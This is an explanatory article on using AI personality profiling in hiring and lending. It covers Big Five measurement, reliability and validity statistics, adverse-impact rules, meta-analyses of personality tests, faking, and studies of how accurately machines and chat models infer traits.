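# Should AI systems profile personality for hiring and lending decisions?

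## What is personality profiling, and where does it enter a decision?

Personality profiling means assigning a person scores or labels for lasting traits, such as how organised, sociable or anxious they are. Psychologists have long done this with questionnaires. Software now also infers these traits from interviews, CVs, social media posts and spending records, and employers and lenders can use the results to decide whom to hire or lend to.

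A recruiter with forty cover letters for one vacancy might paste them into a chat model, a general-purpose AI system that answers typed requests, and ask for a conscientiousness score from 1 to 5 for each applicant. The recruiter then sorts the letters by score. The applicants have not answered any questions about conscientiousness. Some may have used a chat model to draft their letters, in which case their scores partly reflect the software's writing.

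The request needs no special product or training in psychology. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) describes a similar request that used interview transcripts instead of letters. The researchers told GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, to act as a psychologically insightful agent and score each speaker from 1.0 to 5.0 on five traits. The core of one prompt was a single sentence.

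### The Big Five

Those five traits make up the Big Five, which Gosling et al. (2003) call the most widely used and researched model of personality, though they note that not all psychologists accept it. Each trait is a scale rather than a type, so a person is more or less extraverted, and most people fall somewhere in the middle. Each trait also combines narrower tendencies, called facets, such as sociability in the case of extraversion.

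The traits are easiest to understand through the statements psychologists use to measure them. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) publishes a free questionnaire with ten statements for each trait. People rate how accurately each statement describes them, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate).

| Trait | A high scorer tends to be | Agreement raises the score | Agreement lowers the score |
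|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative | "Have a vivid imagination" | "Am not interested in abstract ideas" |
| Conscientiousness | diligent, self-controlled, careful | "Am always prepared" | "Leave my belongings around" |
| Extraversion | bold, talkative | "Am the life of the party" | "Don't talk a lot" |
| Agreeableness | kind, considerate | "Sympathize with others' feelings" | "Insult people" |
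| Neuroticism | easily worried or upset | "Get stressed out easily" | "Am relaxed most of the time" |

IPIP scores neuroticism in reverse, as Emotional Stability, and calls openness Intellect/Imagination. To get a conscientiousness score, the scorer reverses the answers that count against the trait, so that a 5 for "Leave my belongings around" becomes a 1, and then adds up all ten answers. The total runs from 10 to 50.

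On the sample form, people compare themselves with others of their own sex and roughly their own age, and they are promised absolute confidentiality so that they will answer honestly. An employer choosing among applicants cannot easily make that promise, and usually wants to compare people of both sexes and all ages. Good results from anonymous volunteers therefore do not automatically carry over to job applicants.

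### Where scores come from

Questionnaires are the most common source of trait scores, according to *Explainable Personality Prediction Using Answers to Open-Ended Interview Questions*. The paper says employers look for alternatives because most questionnaires are long and tedious and add to the cost of each hire, so few employers use them when recruiting in large numbers. However, the 90-item questionnaire described in *Gender equity in hiring* takes only about 12 minutes. It has a forced-choice format, in which people choose between statements instead of rating each one, and it yields scores on 20 facets, four for each trait. Employers first gave it to a sample of current staff in the occupation (20 human resources employees at one company) and used their answers to build a model for the job.

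An applicant who fills in a questionnaire knows that somebody is measuring personality and sees every question. This also lets applicants give flattering answers, since few people who want a job will agree that they "shirk" their duties. An applicant can contest the result by saying that a question was ambiguous, asking for a retake, or asking a psychologist to check the scoring key if the employer will release it. But applicants seldom see the profile the employer is looking for.

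Employers can instead score how people behave in an interview, a game or a chat. *Measuring Personality through Images* reports an experimental test in which people repeatedly choose between two pictures, drawn from a bank of 150 pairs, and an algorithm converts their choices into Big Five scores. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) examines trait profiling through conversation with a chat model. With these methods, applicants know they are being assessed, and perhaps that the assessment concerns personality, but cannot tell which choice or phrase changed their score. They can still object to the conditions, such as a connection that dropped halfway through, but objecting to the scoring is much harder because they have no specific item to dispute.

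The last source is data that people produced for some other purpose. Grunenberg, Peters and colleagues (2024) say in *Machine learning in recruiting* that computers can predict traits from Facebook profiles, Twitter posts and credit card spending. Their own study used CVs and short text responses. Photographs and bank transactions are also in this category. People may not know that anyone has drawn conclusions about their character from this data, and they can't contest a score they don't know exists. Even if they find out, the right to correct the record doesn't help when every line of a bank statement is correct but the inference from it is wrong.

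Profiling can also use cues that no applicant would guess. In-Mind's *Resumé under the X-ray*, a summary of research on CVs, reports that people with more stays abroad tended to be more agreeable and those from less prestigious universities tended to be higher in neuroticism, which includes proneness to anxiety, though both tendencies were weak.

The forty cover letters fall in this last group. The applicants wrote them to persuade the recruiter that they were suitable, and had no reason to think anybody would read them as a personality test. The grouping depends much more on what the person knew at the time than on the format of the data. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* reviews work by Dai, Jayaratne and Jayatilleke, who built a system to predict traits from over 3 million job interview transcripts. A candidate who believes an interview is about work experience, when software is also scoring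 agreeableness, knows no more about the personality score than the letter writers did.

### Where a score enters a decision

In hiring, employers can use a trait score before anyone applies. A recruiter searching professional networking sites for candidates (sourcing) can filter by predicted personality, and the people left out may never learn of the vacancy. Once applications arrive, the employer can use the score to reject some (screening) or put them in order (ranking). Interviewers can also use it to prepare questions, such as asking a candidate who scored low on conscientiousness about missed deadlines. This last use does the least damage if the score is wrong, because the candidate can respond, though an interviewer who expects carelessness may read it into the answers.

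A lender can use a score to approve or refuse an application, set the credit limit or interest rate, or decide whether to follow a missed payment with a friendly reminder or a debt collector. Refused applicants at least know they were refused, but a borrower who pays two percentage points more because a model took certain card purchases as a sign of impulsiveness sees only the rate, not that it was raised.

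At any of these points, the score may be advice to a person or an automatic cut-off. With a cut-off, software rejects everybody below, say, 3.5, and nobody looks at the file. With advice, a person sees the score next to everything else and can overrule it. In practice, advice can work like a cut-off. If a recruiter sorts forty applicants by score and has time to read only the top ten letters, the other thirty are rejected because of their scores, even though no one set a threshold.

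Commercial tools leave many of these choices to the customer. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* examines two such tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, which rank candidates by how closely their profiles match an ideal one. With Humantic AI, the employer can define that ideal by linking to someone's LinkedIn page. People then decide at which stage to use the ranking and how much weight to give it. Human judgment therefore enters both in choosing the model employee and in using the ranking. A high match means only that a candidate's profile resembles the chosen one, and separate evidence is needed to show that this resemblance predicts good work.

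Under the US standard for job tests, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, ranking applicants may also require stronger evidence than screening them pass/fail with the same test, if ranking has the greater adverse impact (defined below). The Guidelines date from 1978, and their current text is cited here as EEOC (2024), after the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination.

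### How to tell whether a score is any good

Most of the evidence on personality scores comes as correlations. A correlation, r, is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two measures move together. If people with higher conscientiousness scores tend to miss fewer deadlines, the correlation between scores and missed deadlines is negative. If the two have no linear relation, it is 0. The square of r is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. In-Mind reports that CV cues explained about 18% of the variation in conscientiousness, a correlation of roughly 0.42. The cues are therefore informative, but they leave more than four fifths of the differences between people unexplained.

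A measure is reliable if it gives the same person about the same score when repeated. If the recruiter pastes in the same letter on Monday and Thursday and gets 4.1 and then 2.6, the score is unreliable. Even a fairly reliable score has enough error to affect rankings. The usual formula for the typical error in one person's score is the standard deviation of the scores (their spread) times the square root of one minus the reliability. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points and a reliability of 0.8, the typical error is about 0.27 points. That is larger than the gap between a 4.1 and a 3.9, so those scores are weak evidence for ranking one candidate above the other.

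Convergent validity is how well a score agrees with an established measure of the same trait. The researchers behind the picture test, for example, compared its scores with those from a 120-item IPIP questionnaire. They also checked discriminant validity, which requires that a score for one trait not track the questionnaire's score for a different trait.

A score can be reliable and still fail on convergent validity. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) covers tests of three chat models, GPT-4.1 Mini, Meta's LLaMA and DeepSeek, on 555 interviews. The models' scores were highly repeatable, but their correlation with the speakers' own questionnaire results never rose above 0.27, or about 7% of the variation. The questionnaire had only ten items, and short questionnaires are noisy, which may have lowered the correlations, but not by much. If the questionnaire had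 a reliability of 0.7 and the model one of 0.95, both assumed here for illustration, the standard correction would raise 0.27 only to about 0.33. A recruiter who asks the model twice and gets the same answer could easily mistake that for evidence that the score is accurate.

Criterion validity is how well a score predicts the intended outcome. An employer could compare employees' scores at hiring with their supervisors' ratings a year later, and a lender could compare borrowers' scores with whether they repaid. The EEOC asks for data showing that a procedure is "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of job performance". Convergent validity does not guarantee criterion validity. A model could reproduce the scores from a conscientiousness questionnaire perfectly and still be useless for a job in which conscientiousness makes little difference.

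### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

A score can also predict well and still pass one group of people much less often than another. Adverse impact is the name for that pattern, and the usual first check is a ratio:

impact ratio = lower pass rate ÷ higher pass rate

Suppose 90 of 150 men (60%) and 48 of 120 women (40%) pass a personality screen. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. With more than two groups, they compare each group's rate with the highest rate. The Guidelines apply this rule to race, sex and ethnic group, but not to age or disability, which fall under other statutes.

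The four-fifths threshold is a rule of thumb, and the EEOC's text allows for exceptions in both directions. When there are few applicants, the ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance. If the forty letters came from 20 men and 20 women, and 10 men and 7 women made the shortlist, the ratio would be 0.7, but one more woman would raise it to 0.8, which meets the threshold. With tens of thousands of applicants, a ratio of 0.9 meets the threshold, but agencies may still find adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. They may also infer adverse impact if an employer fails to keep the data and has fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest.

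Adverse impact is a statistic and does not by itself make a screen illegal. Under the legal theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice that has an adverse impact can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. SIOP's *The Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures*, from the professional society for workplace psychologists, stresses that testing claims under the Guidelines start from statistics and do not allege intent. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

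The statistic and the theory also have different legal bases, which matters now because the EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have come out by 6 December 2026. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), withdrawal would remove the agency's guidance on how to validate a test but leave disparate impact in place, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act.

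## How well do personality questionnaires predict job performance?

Validated questionnaires provide the strongest case for using personality in hiring. Inferred personality scores are usually meant to estimate what such a questionnaire would have found, so they probably can't predict job performance much better than the questionnaires do.

In 1965, Guion and Gottier reviewed twelve years of studies and concluded that they could not in good conscience recommend personality tests for most hiring decisions. *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007) reports that the average correlation with job performance in the 1965 review was 0.09. Opinion became more favorable after *The Big Five Personality Dimensions and Job Performance* (Barrick and Mount, 1991), a meta-analysis that averaged results across many studies for each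 trait. It found that conscientiousness predicted performance in all five occupational groups examined, from police officers to salespeople. Extraversion predicted it in two of the groups, and the correlations for the remaining traits were under 0.10.

Yet the highest average correlation in the 1991 analysis was only 0.13 before corrections. Measured correlations had hardly changed since 1965, but psychologists had started to correct them.

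### What the corrections do

Most studies measure job performance by a supervisor's rating, and two supervisors often rate the same employee differently. This inconsistency lowers the correlation between questionnaire scores and ratings. To correct for it, researchers divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the reliability is 0.60, a common assumption, a correlation of 0.13 becomes 0.17.

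Another correction adjusts for range restriction. Researchers can only measure the performance of people who got the job. If the employer turned away the least conscientious applicants, the people hired are more alike in conscientiousness than the whole pool was, so the correlation among them understates how well the test would predict performance across all applicants.

Meta-analyses of personality tests often correct for errors in the questionnaire too. That makes sense for a psychologist studying the trait itself, but an employer has to use the questionnaire with its errors.

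### The estimates

Morgeson and colleagues published a discussion among five former editors of the field's two main journals, most of whom had become doubtful about personality tests. One of them, Michael Campion, compared 12 meta-analyses of personality tests with 13 of cognitive ability tests. The median correlation with job performance was 0.10 for personality and 0.20 for cognitive ability, or 0.18 and 0.40 after corrections. Another editor, Kevin Murphy, said that even the most optimistic estimate he had heard, with all five personality traits combined, left 85% of the variation in performance unexplained.

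Two groups replied the same year. Ones, Dilchert, Viswesvaran and Judge argued that combinations of traits, and tests built for a purpose such as measuring integrity, predict better than any single scale. Tett and Christiansen argued that averaging across jobs hides how well traits can predict performance, because a trait that helps in one job can hurt in another and the results cancel out. The editors answered both in *Are We Getting Fooled Again?* (2007) and kept their view.

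Most psychologists now start from the estimates in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The paper puts the correlation with job performance at 0.19 for conscientiousness and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions. The well-known 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter gave 0.31 and 0.51.

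"Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection" (2022) argues that earlier researchers overcorrected for range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among people who were hired than among all applicants. They took large corrections from the few studies of real applicants and applied them to every study. But about 80% of the studies in this field test current employees, whom the employer hired by some other method. Choosing people by interview barely narrows the spread of their questionnaire scores, because interview ratings and questionnaire scores are only weakly related. Even if the hiring method and the new test correlate at 0.50, the spread of test scores shrinks by no more than about 10% unless the employer was extremely selective.

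For conscientiousness, however, this mattered little. The estimate fell from 0.31 to 0.19 mainly because newer meta-analyses had found lower correlations. The 0.19 is corrected for unreliable ratings but not for range restriction. The 0.42 for interviews has the same correction for ratings, and one of the two meta-analyses behind it also corrects for range restriction in the roughly one quarter of its studies that tested applicants. Without any corrections, the averages are 0.16 for conscientiousness and 0.32 for interviews, so the interview predicts about twice as well either way. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists conscientiousness at 0.21, which is also 0.16 divided by the square root of 0.60. The difference between 0.19 and 0.21 is too small to affect anything below.

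Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, objected that range restriction can matter among current employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can, but only if the old hiring method correlated above 0.70 with the new test and the employer hired no more than one applicant in ten. They think few studies meet both conditions. The dispute makes little difference for personality, since the largest range correction they consider plausible would raise conscientiousness's correlation with job performance from 0.19 to 0.22.

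Later work has changed the estimate little. *Big five personality traits and performance*, a synthesis of more than 50 meta-analyses, reports that conscientiousness correlates at 0.20 with job performance and at 0.28 with academic performance. *Personality and job performance* (2025), a review of recent research, reports that conscientiousness is still the strongest predictor among the five traits. It also reports that HEXACO, a six-trait model that includes honesty-humility, explains more of the variation in performance than the Big Five does.

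Cognitive ability tests looked more than twice as good as personality tests in 2007, but *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship*, which covers 153 samples from this century, reports a corrected correlation with job performance of only 0.22 for cognitive ability tests. A conscientiousness questionnaire now predicts performance about as well as a reasoning test, mostly because the estimate for the reasoning test has come down.

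### What a correlation of 0.19 is worth

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by questionnaire score and hires the top 20%. If scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the people hired score on average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean of all applicants. If performance is also normally distributed and rises in a straight line with the score, the expected gain is

expected performance of those hired = r × 1.40

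measured in standard deviations of performance. For conscientiousness, 0.19 × 1.40 is about 0.27. For a structured interview, 0.42 × 1.40 is about 0.59. Hiring at random would give an average performer, at the 50th percentile of applicants. A hire 0.27 standard deviations above average is at about the 60th percentile, and one 0.59 above is at about the 72nd.

An employer choosing between two people may care more about how often the score picks the right one. On the same assumptions, the chance that the higher scorer of two random applicants is also the better performer is

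chance of ranking a pair correctly = 0.5 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

with the arcsine in radians. This gives about 56% for the questionnaire and 64% for the interview, where a coin toss would give 50%.

A score that is right 56% of the time is more useful to an employer who hires many people. Across a thousand hires, a small average improvement in performance can repay the cost of a cheap questionnaire many times over. But when a recruiter compares two applicants, the score ranks them wrongly 44% of the time, so it is a very weak reason to reject either one.

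Assuming a straight-line relationship between traits and performance may also make questionnaires look more useful than they are. In-Sue Oh and colleagues used machine learning to look for curved relationships and found that extremely high conscientiousness brought no further gain in performance, according to Fox School of Business' *Revisiting the Nature and Strength of the Personality Job Performance Relations*. An employer who hires the highest scorers is choosing among people in that range. The more flexible models predicted performance only slightly better than the ordinary ones, so more complex statistics are unlikely to get much more out of the same answers.

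The correlations also vary widely around their averages, which gives Tett and Christiansen some support. The correlation between conscientiousness and job performance is 0.02 or lower in the weakest tenth of settings and close to 0.4 in the best tenth. An employer that has not run its own study doesn't know where in this range its setting falls. Structured interviews vary as much, but in 90% of settings their correlation is at least 0.18, which is about the average for conscientiousness.

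The questionnaire adds even less when the employer has other evidence. When Sackett and colleagues calculated the best weights for six predictors used together, structured interviews got 0.39, integrity tests 0.28 and conscientiousness −0.04. The weight for conscientiousness is effectively zero because the other measures already capture what the questionnaire would add. The questionnaire's advantage is that an employer can buy it ready-made and give it to thousands of people, which is hard to do with a structured interview.

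### Questions about work, and labels about people

Questionnaires predict job performance better when they ask about behaviour at work. The change can be as small as adding "at work" to each statement, or telling people to answer as they behave in their job. The corrected correlations below come from Sackett and colleagues.

| Trait | General questions | Questions about work |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.19 | 0.25 |
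| Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Openness | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The work-related figures are less certain because they come from far fewer people, about 3,500 for conscientiousness compared with more than 100,000 for the general questions. But the difference between the two sets of figures has a plausible explanation. When Robert Dipboye, another of the five editors, gave standard personality tests to students, they kept asking what the statements meant. For "I am always prepared", they wanted to know how often "always" was and which situation the statement referred to. One applicant may think of client meetings and another of family holidays, so their answers can differ for reasons unrelated to the job.

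Researchers need to choose the measure of job performance as carefully as the questions. Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence*, argue that a test should match the part of the work it is meant to predict. Conscientiousness might predict well who will follow safety procedures but poorly who will design a good product, and an overall performance rating mixes the two.

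The Myers-Briggs test divides people in two on each of four scales and gives them a four-letter type, such as INTJ. Its publisher, the Myers-Briggs Company, accepts that any test used for selection needs adequate reliability and evidence that it relates to the job. Sorting people into types makes both harder to achieve, because somebody just past the midpoint of a scale gets the same letter as somebody at the far end. If a scale's scores are normally distributed, splitting them at the middle reduces their correlation with job performance by a fifth, for example from 0.19 to about 0.15.

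Types are also unstable. If r is a scale's reliability, the formula for ranking a pair gives the chance that a person falls on the same side of the midpoint twice. With an illustrative reliability of 0.8, that chance is about 80% per letter. If the four scales are independent, only about 40% of people would get the same four letters on a second attempt. Ranking applicants by type also requires evidence that one type is better for the job, which the label was supposed to supply.

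### Faking

Personality questionnaires depend on honest answers, but applicants want the job and may not give them. Campion found 112 articles on faking published up to May 2002. Thirty-nine studies tested whether people can distort their scores, and virtually all found that they can. Real applicants seem to distort their scores less than they could. Of 14 studies of applicants, seven found that they scored higher than people who weren't applying, four found some faking but less than expected, and three found similar scores.

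Researchers disagree about whether faking harms prediction. Eight of the studies Campion found reported that faking affected the correlation with performance, and ten reported that it did not. Faking can barely change the correlation and still change who gets hired, because the correlation describes all applicants, while employers hire only the highest scorers. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants exaggerate enough to raise their scores by one standard deviation, and that exaggerating is unrelated to how well they would do the job. The correlation falls only from 0.19 to 0.18, but if the employer hires the ten highest scorers, the exaggerators get about three of the ten jobs instead of one.

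Faking a personality test doesn't show that an applicant can work out what an employer wants if software does it for them. This defeats some psychologists' argument that faking is useful information because many jobs reward that skill, an argument that was already a little weak. In *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie (2024) gave four chat models a job description and asked for ideal answers to a personality test, then compared them with students who had the same task. GPT-4, the strongest of the four and now an old model, scored better than the students on both ordinary rating scales and the forced-choice format, which test designers adopted partly because it is harder to fake. If a chat model raised those ten applicants' scores by two standard deviations instead of one, they would get about six of the ten jobs.

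Employers have few good defences against faked answers. Campion found 33 studies of how to detect them, of which 12 had some success, seven had none, and the rest only proposed methods. All of them predate chat models. Dipboye suggested that employers stop trying to catch faking, tell applicants which traits they are measuring, and let them explain their answers. This is more honest, but he admitted it might not make the tests predict any better. It is also slower, and speed was what made questionnaires attractive.

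Morgeson and colleagues concluded that research should look for alternatives to self-report. One is a score inferred from an interview or CV, which applicants cannot raise by choosing more flattering answers. But when chat models scored 555 interviews, their scores never correlated above 0.27 with the speakers' own questionnaire answers. The questionnaire's correlation with job performance is itself only 0.19. If an inferred score predicts performance only through what it shares with the questionnaire, its correlation with performance is at most 0.27 × 0.19, or about 0.05. It would then rank a random pair of applicants correctly about 52% of the time. An inferred score could do better by picking up something else, such as job knowledge or fluent speech, but the employer would then be selecting on that while calling it personality.

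## How accurately can machines infer personality?

A machine's personality score estimates the result of another measurement, usually the person's own questionnaire answers or ratings by people who watched them. Researchers test its accuracy by correlating the two across many people. The correlations range from about zero to 0.65, and much of that variation depends on the data the machine was given and the measurement it was trying to match.

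### How a machine produces a score

In supervised learning, software learns from people whose scores researchers already know. Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) built such models from recorded mock interviews in *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*. Their software transcribed the speech and counted words, short phrases and categories of words, such as words about anxiety. It also measured pitch and loudness, and tracked head position and 19 facial movements.

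The model adds these numbers up, each with its own weight:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is one measurement, such as the number of words spoken. Each b is a weight, which the software chooses so that the predictions match the known scores as closely as possible. With hundreds of measurements and only a few hundred people, some measurements will match the scores by luck. If three very organised people happened to mention sailing, the model might treat sailing as a sign of conscientiousness. To limit this, the researchers used elastic net regression, which penalises large weights and pushes many of them to zero. They also split the people into ten groups, fitted the model to nine, predicted the scores of the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted the scores of every group. The resulting correlations show how well the model predicts the scores of people whose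 data was not used to fit it.

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, needs no such training. The user pastes in a transcript, describes the scale and asks for a number. The model draws on patterns it learned from a vast body of general text. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* tested two kinds of prompt. One asked only for a number for each trait. The other, a chain-of-thought prompt, had the model find cues in the speaker's words and consider what they implied before giving a score.

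A model that has no known scores to learn from can score a recruiter's forty cover letters in a minute, but its numbers aren't tied to the questionnaire's scale. The questionnaire put about 100 speakers in the high range for agreeableness and for conscientiousness, and the models put up to nearly 300 more there. If a recruiter rejected everyone the model scored below 3.5, that cut-off would not mean the same thing as 3.5 on the questionnaire.

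### Matching the person or matching the observer

Predicting how people rate their own personality is different from predicting how a stranger would rate it. People answer a questionnaire from a lifetime of knowing their own habits and worries, though with some wish to look good. An interviewer sees only a few minutes of behaviour, which reveals talkativeness much better than whether someone pays their bills on time.

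Hickman and colleagues collected self-ratings and trained raters' scores for the same 1,073 video interviewees: 324 online workers and two groups of 432 and 317 students. The raters' conscientiousness scores correlated with the interviewees' own at only 0.09 on average. For extraversion, the easiest trait to see, the average correlation was 0.33. A model that copied the raters' conscientiousness scores perfectly would therefore be almost useless for predicting how interviewees rated themselves on that trait.

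The researchers trained separate models to predict self-reports and raters' scores. The models trained on self-reports had an average correlation of about 0.10 with self-reports, and an average of 0.01 for conscientiousness, the trait employers most want. The models trained on raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.41 with those scores, including 0.65 for extraversion, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.27 for emotional stability. For extraversion, the models' scores agreed with the panel's average better than individual raters' scores agreed with one another.

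The software predicted the raters' scores more accurately than the interviewees' self-reports because the raters judged the same video it analysed, while the self-reports drew on things that never appeared on screen. The software learned which behaviour makes an interviewee look conscientious to a student assistant with an hour or two of training. Its scores could be useful to an employer who trusts such impressions, but they are weak evidence of how conscientious the interviewee is.

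In all three samples, the conscientiousness models gave higher scores for talking more and using long words, and lower scores for words such as "yes" and "OK". The extraversion models gave higher scores for talking more, speaking loudly and quickly, and varied smiling. Most people would recognise these cues as signs of the traits, but they are also signs of being comfortable in an interview.

### Getting the same score twice

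Most reliability tests of language models check whether a model gives the same answer when it rereads the same text, not whether it would give that answer from different text by the same person. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* ran GPT-4o Mini three times on the same transcripts and found agreement between runs of 0.81 or higher for every trait, with perfect agreement for conscientiousness. It tested no other model for repeatability.

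An employer needs to know whether the same person would get a similar score in another interview. Hickman and colleagues had 99 students answer the same questions twice, about 16 days apart on average. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.50 for models trained on raters' judgments and 0.46 for models trained on self-reports. Among the rater-trained models, the correlation was highest for extraversion (0.70) and conscientiousness (0.65) and lowest for emotional stability (0.23). Personality questionnaires have retest correlations of 0.63 to 0.83 over six years. With a reliability of 0.65, the typical error in one person's score is about 0.6 standard deviations, enough to move an average applicant into the top third.

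Models trained on different samples also gave inconsistent scores. The correlation between one model's score for a student's first interview and another model's score for the second averaged 0.66 for extraversion and 0.05 for emotional stability. Two vendors that trained on different recordings could therefore give the same applicant unrelated scores for how well they handle stress.

### From mock interviews to real ones

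Vendors often train a model on one set of interview questions and let each customer write new ones. Models trained on raters' scores still worked fairly well on new questions. When Hickman and colleagues tested each model on people from the other two samples, who had answered different questions, the average correlation with the raters' scores fell only from about 0.40 to 0.37. For models trained on self-reports, the correlation fell below 0.10.

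A ready-made scorer built on Twitter posts did worse. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019) tested it on interview transcripts in *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language*. They found no evidence that it measured extraversion or conscientiousness, and its neuroticism scores ran in the opposite direction from what theory predicted. A vendor's accuracy figure from social media therefore doesn't show how accurately its product will score interviews.

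None of the speakers in these interviews was competing for a job. In *Validity evidence for personality scores from algorithms trained on low-stakes verbal data*, Stevenor, Hickman and colleagues (2024) applied models trained on raters' scores of low-stakes interviews to 107 interviews where the outcome mattered. The models' scores were again closer to the interviewers' ratings than to the applicants' own ratings or their references' ratings. The scores for every trait except emotional stability also correlated strongly with the number of words the applicant spoke.

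That last result casts doubt on the claim that inferred scores resist faking, because applicants can learn to talk for longer even if they can't look up the right answers to interview questions. Stevenor and colleagues also found that the scores separated the five traits poorly. This happens when a model's scores for every trait reflect one overall judgment of the applicant as good or bad, as many interviewers' ratings do. However, the applicants' own questionnaires also separated the traits poorly.

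### What language models manage

The idea that computers can judge character well comes in large part from research on Facebook. Grunenberg and colleagues list the main results. Youyou and colleagues (2015) predicted users' traits from the pages they had "liked", and the predictions had an average correlation of 0.45 with the users' questionnaire answers. Park and colleagues (2015) reached 0.41 using status updates from more than 71,000 users, with about 4,100 words from each. Correlations were lower for other kinds of data, at 0.21 for spending records and 0.17 for music preferences.

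Few employers have thousands of a candidate's casual posts. Grunenberg and colleagues used material that recruiters do have, CVs and short written answers, from 8,313 people who had signed up with an Australian agency that places students in jobs. Their model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with applicants' personality scores when based on CVs alone, and 0.25 when the written answers were added. A model given only each applicant's gender averaged 0.06. Recruiters did worse than the software in earlier studies, where they could judge only extraversion better than chance from written CVs, with a correlation of 0.15.

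Software can judge character better than the recruiter it replaces, which is an argument for using it. But recruiters tend to judge character poorly, and they could do better without software. A recruiter who wants to know whether applicants finish what they start can ask them all for an example and score the answers.

Language models that nobody has trained for the task do about as well as the trained models, and sometimes better:

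- Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook posts, and the scores correlated at 0.29 to 0.33 with self-reports. GPT-4 was the better of the two.
- Piastra and Catellani got about 0.25 to 0.40 from written text with ChatGPT-4. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, so a recruiter can't keep the confident scores and throw away the rest.
- In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, which summarises both of those studies, the researchers had 33 people chat with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. The correlation with a 50-item questionnaire ran from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, with 0.42 for conscientiousness.

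The 555 interviews produced the least favourable result. The headline correlation of 0.27 was for a single questionnaire statement, "tends to be lazy". The highest correlation for a whole trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness with GPT-4.1 Mini, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait. Meta's model had correlations of −0.10 for extraversion and neuroticism, so the people it rated as more extraverted rated themselves, if anything, as slightly less so. Chain-of-thought prompting didn't improve the correlations.

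### Why the results differ

Part of the gap comes from the questions. The Gemini study asked 20 questions, four for each trait. One was about something important the person had to get done that week and how it went. The model could follow up for as many as ten messages. In the 555 interviews, people living through difficult events, such as illness or stress at work, talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Someone describing an illness may reveal little about some traits, such as how tidy they are.

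Hickman and colleagues' samples allow a rough check, because the questions became more pointed from one sample to the next. Models trained on self-reports averaged 0.06 when people talked about fairly open topics, 0.11 when the questions covered leadership and teamwork, and 0.19 when the researchers wrote one question for each trait. This trend is consistent with the idea that more pointed questions improve accuracy, though the samples also differed in other ways.

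The amount of text also matters. When the researchers gave GPT-4o Mini about the first hundred words of an interview, most correlations fell below 0.06. With about a thousand words, conscientiousness and agreeableness reached 0.21 and 0.22. A cover letter usually falls between those lengths, and its writer has polished it for one reader. Grunenberg and colleagues list cover letters among the texts that researchers have yet to study.

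Part of the difference comes from the questionnaires, which had two statements per trait for the 555 interviews and ten in the Gemini study. Correcting for the noise in the shorter one adds only about 0.05, too little to explain the whole gap from 0.25 to 0.42.

Much of this could be due to chance. With 33 people, a correlation of 0.42 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.67, so the true figure could be lower than the one from the 555 interviews. The participants were mostly young, educated and comfortable with technology, and had no reason to impress anyone. They rated the model's profile and the questionnaire's profile as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. But the two methods gave significantly different average scores for agreeableness and extraversion, and the participants' ratings did not reflect this, so people's judgments of their own profiles are weak evidence of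 accuracy.

Newer models might read the same text better. None of the tests above used a model from 2026, and the models in the study of 555 interviews were already small or cheap when the researchers chose them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, report a more favourable result, in which GPT-4 conducted the personality interview itself and reached up to 0.44. They still conclude that language models cannot replace validated tests where the stakes are high, but much of the work they review is on older systems, so this may not hold for the strongest current ones.

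The gains may be modest, however. Grunenberg and colleagues found that a simple linear model did nearly as well on CVs as a more complex one, which suggests that the CVs limit accuracy more than the software does. Even ratings by peers, such as co-workers, typically correlate with people's own questionnaire answers at only 0.30 to 0.41. A very capable model reading a one-page letter has much less information than a co-worker does.

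### Do inferred scores predict how people work?

Agreement with a questionnaire is only a step towards predicting job performance, and direct evidence on job performance is scarce. Hickman and colleagues had no job outcomes, so they compared their rater-trained scores with the students' academic records. In one sample, the conscientiousness scores correlated with school grades at 0.11 and 0.21, depending on the model, and did not correlate significantly with college grades.

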